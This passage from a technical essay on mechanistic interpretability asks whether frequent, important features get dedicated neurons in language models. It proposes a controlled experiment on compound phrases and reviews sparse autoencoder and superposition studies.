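For phrases, the text itself provides an estimate that doesn't involve the model's neurons at all. Recognising "social security" is useful to the extent that the phrase predicts the next word better than "security" alone does:

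$$g = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{social security}) \,\ln \frac{P(w \mid \text{social security})}{P(w \mid \text{security})}$$

Suppose "number" follows "social security" 20% of the time but follows "security" in general only 2% of the time, and the other words keep their relative proportions. Then $g$ is about 0.30 nats. For rare phrases, raw counts make this estimate too high, because the next word looks more predictable in a small sample than it is. A much larger language model could supply the probabilities instead. The formula also covers only the next word, so it misses any benefit later in the passage.

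Context features need an intervention on the model. Instead of ablating one neuron, a researcher can remove the feature's direction from the whole layer. If $d$ is the difference between the average activations with and without the feature, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the overall average, the new activations are

$$a' = a - \left[(a-\mu)\cdot d\right] d$$

Removing the direction $d$ works the same way whether $d$ lies along one neuron or involves hundreds. But it also removes part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with $d$, and other layers may still contain the information.

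The way a researcher removes a feature can greatly change the result. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, tried to erase classes of named entity from Gemma-2-2B's internal activations. Zeroing the most active coordinates raised perplexity by 23.6, while reducing each activation according to how typical it was of the target class raised it by only 0.2. Accuracy fell more on the target class than on other classes with both methods, by 13 percentage points with zeroing and 8 with the graded reduction. Estimates of importance are therefore comparable only if the researcher removes every feature in the same way, and using more than one method is safer.

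### Too many differences between phrases and contexts

Even with good measurements, comparing compound words with context features can't isolate a cause, because the two groups differ in many ways.

| Property | Compound words | Context features |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Each phrase is rare | Often active throughout a passage |
| Importance | Affects a few predictions | Affects many predictions |
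| Exclusivity | Only one two-word phrase can end at a token | Some occur together, but languages seldom do |
| Detection | Two specific tokens | Many weak cues |
| Strength | Present or absent | Can vary in degree |
| Layers examined | Mostly early | Mostly middle |
| Activations used by the probe | Last token | Average over a passage |

Any of the first six differences could affect whether a feature gets its own neuron, and the last could affect whether a researcher finds it. Adding more phrases and languages wouldn't help separate these effects, because each new example would have the same combination of properties as the others in its group.

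### A controlled comparison

A better test would compare two-token phrases with the same grammatical form, such as an adjective and a noun. Phrases of equal length are mutually exclusive, so exclusivity would be constant. A researcher could choose 300 phrases with frequencies from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 million, and include more and less important phrases at every frequency to separate the effects of frequency and importance.

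The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. Estimate each phrase's density from the training text and its importance from the formula above.
2. Collect 500 occurrences of each phrase by searching the text, so that estimates for rare phrases are as precise as those for common ones.
3. Record every neuron's activations on these occurrences and on a shared sample of 100 million ordinary tokens.
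4. Choose the best neuron and its threshold for each phrase on half the data, and calculate its score on the other half.
5. Repeat the search with an equal number of random directions.
6. Repeat everything in several models that differ only in their random seed.

The base-rate problem makes F1 scores hard to compare across these phrases. Suppose the best neurons for two phrases both have a recall of 95% and are active on 1 in 100,000 other tokens. If one phrase has a density of 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a million, their F1 scores in ordinary text are 0.93 and 0.16. A graph of F1 against density would appear to confirm the theory, even though the neurons are equally selective.

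To correct for this, a researcher can measure recall and the false positive rate on ordinary text, then calculate what the F1 would be if every phrase had the same density. At a density of 1 in 100,000, both neurons in the example would score 0.64. The uncorrected score shows whether a neuron is dedicated in practice, while the corrected score shows whether rare phrases have less selective neurons.

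With density $p$, importance $g$ and the corrected score for each phrase, a simple model of the results is

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln p + \beta_2 \ln g + \beta_3 c + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ stands for other properties that might matter, such as how common each word is on its own. The theory predicts that $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both positive. The random directions show how much of the relationship would appear without any alignment between phrases and neurons.

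A researcher who trains small models could also assign the frequencies at random, by inserting pairs of words that never occur together, such as "violet engine", into the training text at randomly chosen rates. Making a particular word follow each phrase 10%, 50% or 90% of the time would set the phrase's importance in advance. These phrases would be less natural than real ones, but their frequency couldn't be related to anything else about them.

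### Results that would count against the theory

The strongest evidence against the density prediction would be a corrected score that stayed flat or fell as density increased over several orders of magnitude, among equally important phrases. It would also count against the theory if rare, unimportant phrases repeatedly had dedicated neurons while frequent, important ones in the same layer shared neurons. If different phrases had dedicated neurons in each training run, regardless of density and importance, chance would be the better explanation.

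Finding that all the phrases share neurons would not refute the theory, because they could all fall below the threshold for a dedicated neuron. That threshold differs between the toy models, and only the order in which features cross it is the same. The experiment is therefore informative only if some phrases have dedicated neurons and others don't.

Probes may also score poorly on rare phrases because the phrases share neurons, or because the layer doesn't represent them at all. Comparing one-neuron probes with larger ones helps to separate these cases. Training may also affect rare tokens differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites earlier work in which weight decay disproportionately affected rare tokens without this being visible in the average loss.

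A positive result would leave another explanation open. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time. This prevented superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic. The paper explains why using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active for only one feature, the average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it is active for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Sharing the neuron gives a lower loss because it always narrows the four possibilities to two.

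The same reasoning extends to unequal frequencies. The loss equals the entropy of the features minus the entropy of the neuron's on-off state, so the best neuron is active as close to half the time as possible. If feature A has probability $a$ and the other three are equally likely, a neuron for A alone is best when $a$ exceeds 0.4. Frequent features can therefore have their own neurons while rarer ones share neurons, without any superposition.

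One can tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the layer still distinguishes the features that share a neuron. In Bricken and colleagues' example, the neuron has the same activation for both features, and no probe could separate them. In superposition, a probe that combines several neurons should be able to separate them.

### Frequency in learned dictionaries

Researchers have come closest to measuring the effect of frequency in sparse autoencoders. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from 2024, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. They chose 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt and took the five most active units on the last token. Claude described what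 activated each unit, and a person judged whether any description specifically matched the concept.

Frequent concepts almost always had a unit, and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which half the concepts had a unit was similar across the categories. It was slightly below one occurrence per N tokens, where N is the number of working units in the autoencoder. The three autoencoders had about 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million working units.

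The threshold therefore fell by a factor of more than ten while the language model stayed the same. It mainly reflects the size of the autoencoder, so we can infer little from it about where the model stops giving features their own direction. For example, Claude could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had units for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues also point out that the autoencoders learned from text very similar to the model's training data, so frequency in either dataset could be what matters. Training an autoencoder on text full of elements that are rare in the model's training data would help to separate the two explanations.

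Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, examined units that respond to a single word and its variants, in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Words ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 in frequency accounted for 66.5% of these units, 2.5 times their share in the comparison group. This doesn't show that moderately common words are the most likely to have a unit, because that range contains nine times as many words as the top 1,000 and would have more units even if every word had exactly one. Testing the density prediction requires measuring what share of words at each frequency have a unit.

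Cho and colleagues also removed the units one at a time and measured the change in the word's logit, the score the model gives it before converting scores to probabilities.

| Type of word | Typical frequency rank in GPT-2 | Average change in logit | Units with a clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | 50 to 500 | −0.220 | 38% |
| Numbers and digits | 500 to 5,000 | −0.522 | 58% |
| Proper nouns | 1,200 to 4,500 | −0.070 | 13% |
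| Content nouns | 1,500 to 6,100 | −0.063 | 13% |

Removing a unit for a number changed the word's logit more than twice as much as removing one for a function word, although function words are more common. Frequency is evidently a poor substitute for a measure of importance. But the change in one word's logit doesn't measure the change in loss, and it depends on the autoencoder. In the Gemma 2 models, the word's rank no more than doubled after 62% to 71% of removals. In two Llama-based models with another family of autoencoders, this was true of 96% to 98% of removals, which suggests that other units compensated.

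### Frequency and the model's own neurons

Recent studies that relate frequency to neurons mostly examine how a model predicts rare words rather than whether rare features share neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (2025) ablated neurons in Pythia and measured the loss on correctly spelled English words of below-median frequency. A small group of neurons had a particularly large effect, with some making rare words more likely and others making them less likely.

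*Distributed Specialization* (2025) found that a few neurons had a high and nearly constant influence on rare tokens, and that influence fell off across the remaining neurons. It found no such group for common tokens. This doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that frequent features are the first to get dedicated neurons, because the analysis treats rare tokens as one large class. A neuron that makes thousands of rare words more likely isn't dedicated to any one of them, and may have a single role, such as adjusting the model's confidence.

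*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes closer to the controlled design because it varies token frequency while looking for the parts of a model that perform a task. But it studies whole circuits rather than how many features each neuron represents.

Shi and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that relates frequency to superposition more directly. Liu and colleagues treat every token as a feature and examine the vectors that convert the residual stream into predictions. If many directions are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, their squared overlaps average $1/m$, and they argue that the loss should then fall in proportion to $1/m$. In real language models, the fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the predicted 1. The prediction holds only for some distributions of feature frequency, and the measured token frequencies were within that range. This supports interference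 as an explanation of how loss depends on width, but it doesn't show which tokens get their own neuron, because these vectors have no privileged basis.

### Neurons compared with learned units

If features share neurons, an autoencoder should find units that match features better than the neurons do. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Several of the learned units they studied in detail had specific roles and no corresponding neuron.

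Templeton and colleagues studied a much larger model and checked whether its neurons matched the units of an autoencoder. They correlated a random sample of units from their smallest autoencoder with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the units, the highest correlation was 0.3 or lower. Randomly chosen units were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

A low correlation such as 0.3 could mean that the neuron responds equally strongly to other rare features whose combined frequency is ten times as high. It could also mean that about eleven monosemantic neurons each detect part of the feature. This kind of splitting can also hide matches between separately trained models. In both cases, most of these features have no dedicated neuron, but only in the first do features share neurons.

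Fereidouni and colleagues measured how much parts of speech overlap in the units they activate, although their "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream after the last layer, not MLP neurons. For each of four parts of speech, they selected the 80 coordinates of Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activation. About 38% of the selected coordinates were common to all four, compared with 18% for an autoencoder with 16,000 units. Some of the overlap among coordinates may come from the few that are unusually large on most text, since these would rank highly for every part of speech.

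Another score, from 0 to 1, measures how well each unit's activations separate classes. On 14 categories of encyclopedia text, the residual stream's coordinates averaged 0.405 and the autoencoder's units averaged 0.621, or 0.680 with 65,000 units. The score favours sparse units, because a unit that is active for only one class automatically scores 1. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so we should expect its coordinates to score poorly, and their poor scores don't show that MLP neurons are polysemantic.

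Comparisons that use MLP neurons are more favourable to them. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best single neuron outperformed the best transcoder unit on average across 113 probing tasks. In their subject-verb experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues also compared neurons with autoencoder units. They kept a chosen set of units, fixed all the others at their average activation, and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct verb. If $m$ is that preference, the set's faithfulness is

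$$\frac{m(\text{set}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing kept})}$$

A value of 1 means that the set reproduces the model's full preference. About 200 neurons came close to this, roughly the same as the number of autoencoder units needed. But when the researchers chose neurons using an older method of estimating each neuron's effect, they still needed somewhat more neurons than autoencoder units.

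In a second experiment, the model answered 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For most questions, rescaling a single neuron in layer 23 changed the most likely answer from the capital to the state. A single neuron can therefore have a large effect even in a model of this size, at least on a narrow task.

A small set of neurons can perform a task without being dedicated to it. The test sentences all concerned subjects and verbs, so they contained nothing else that the 200 neurons might respond to, just as the compound-word datasets contained no unrelated phrases. Researchers could still use this method to help test the density prediction by comparing how many neurons the model needs for common and rare verbs in sentences with identical grammar.
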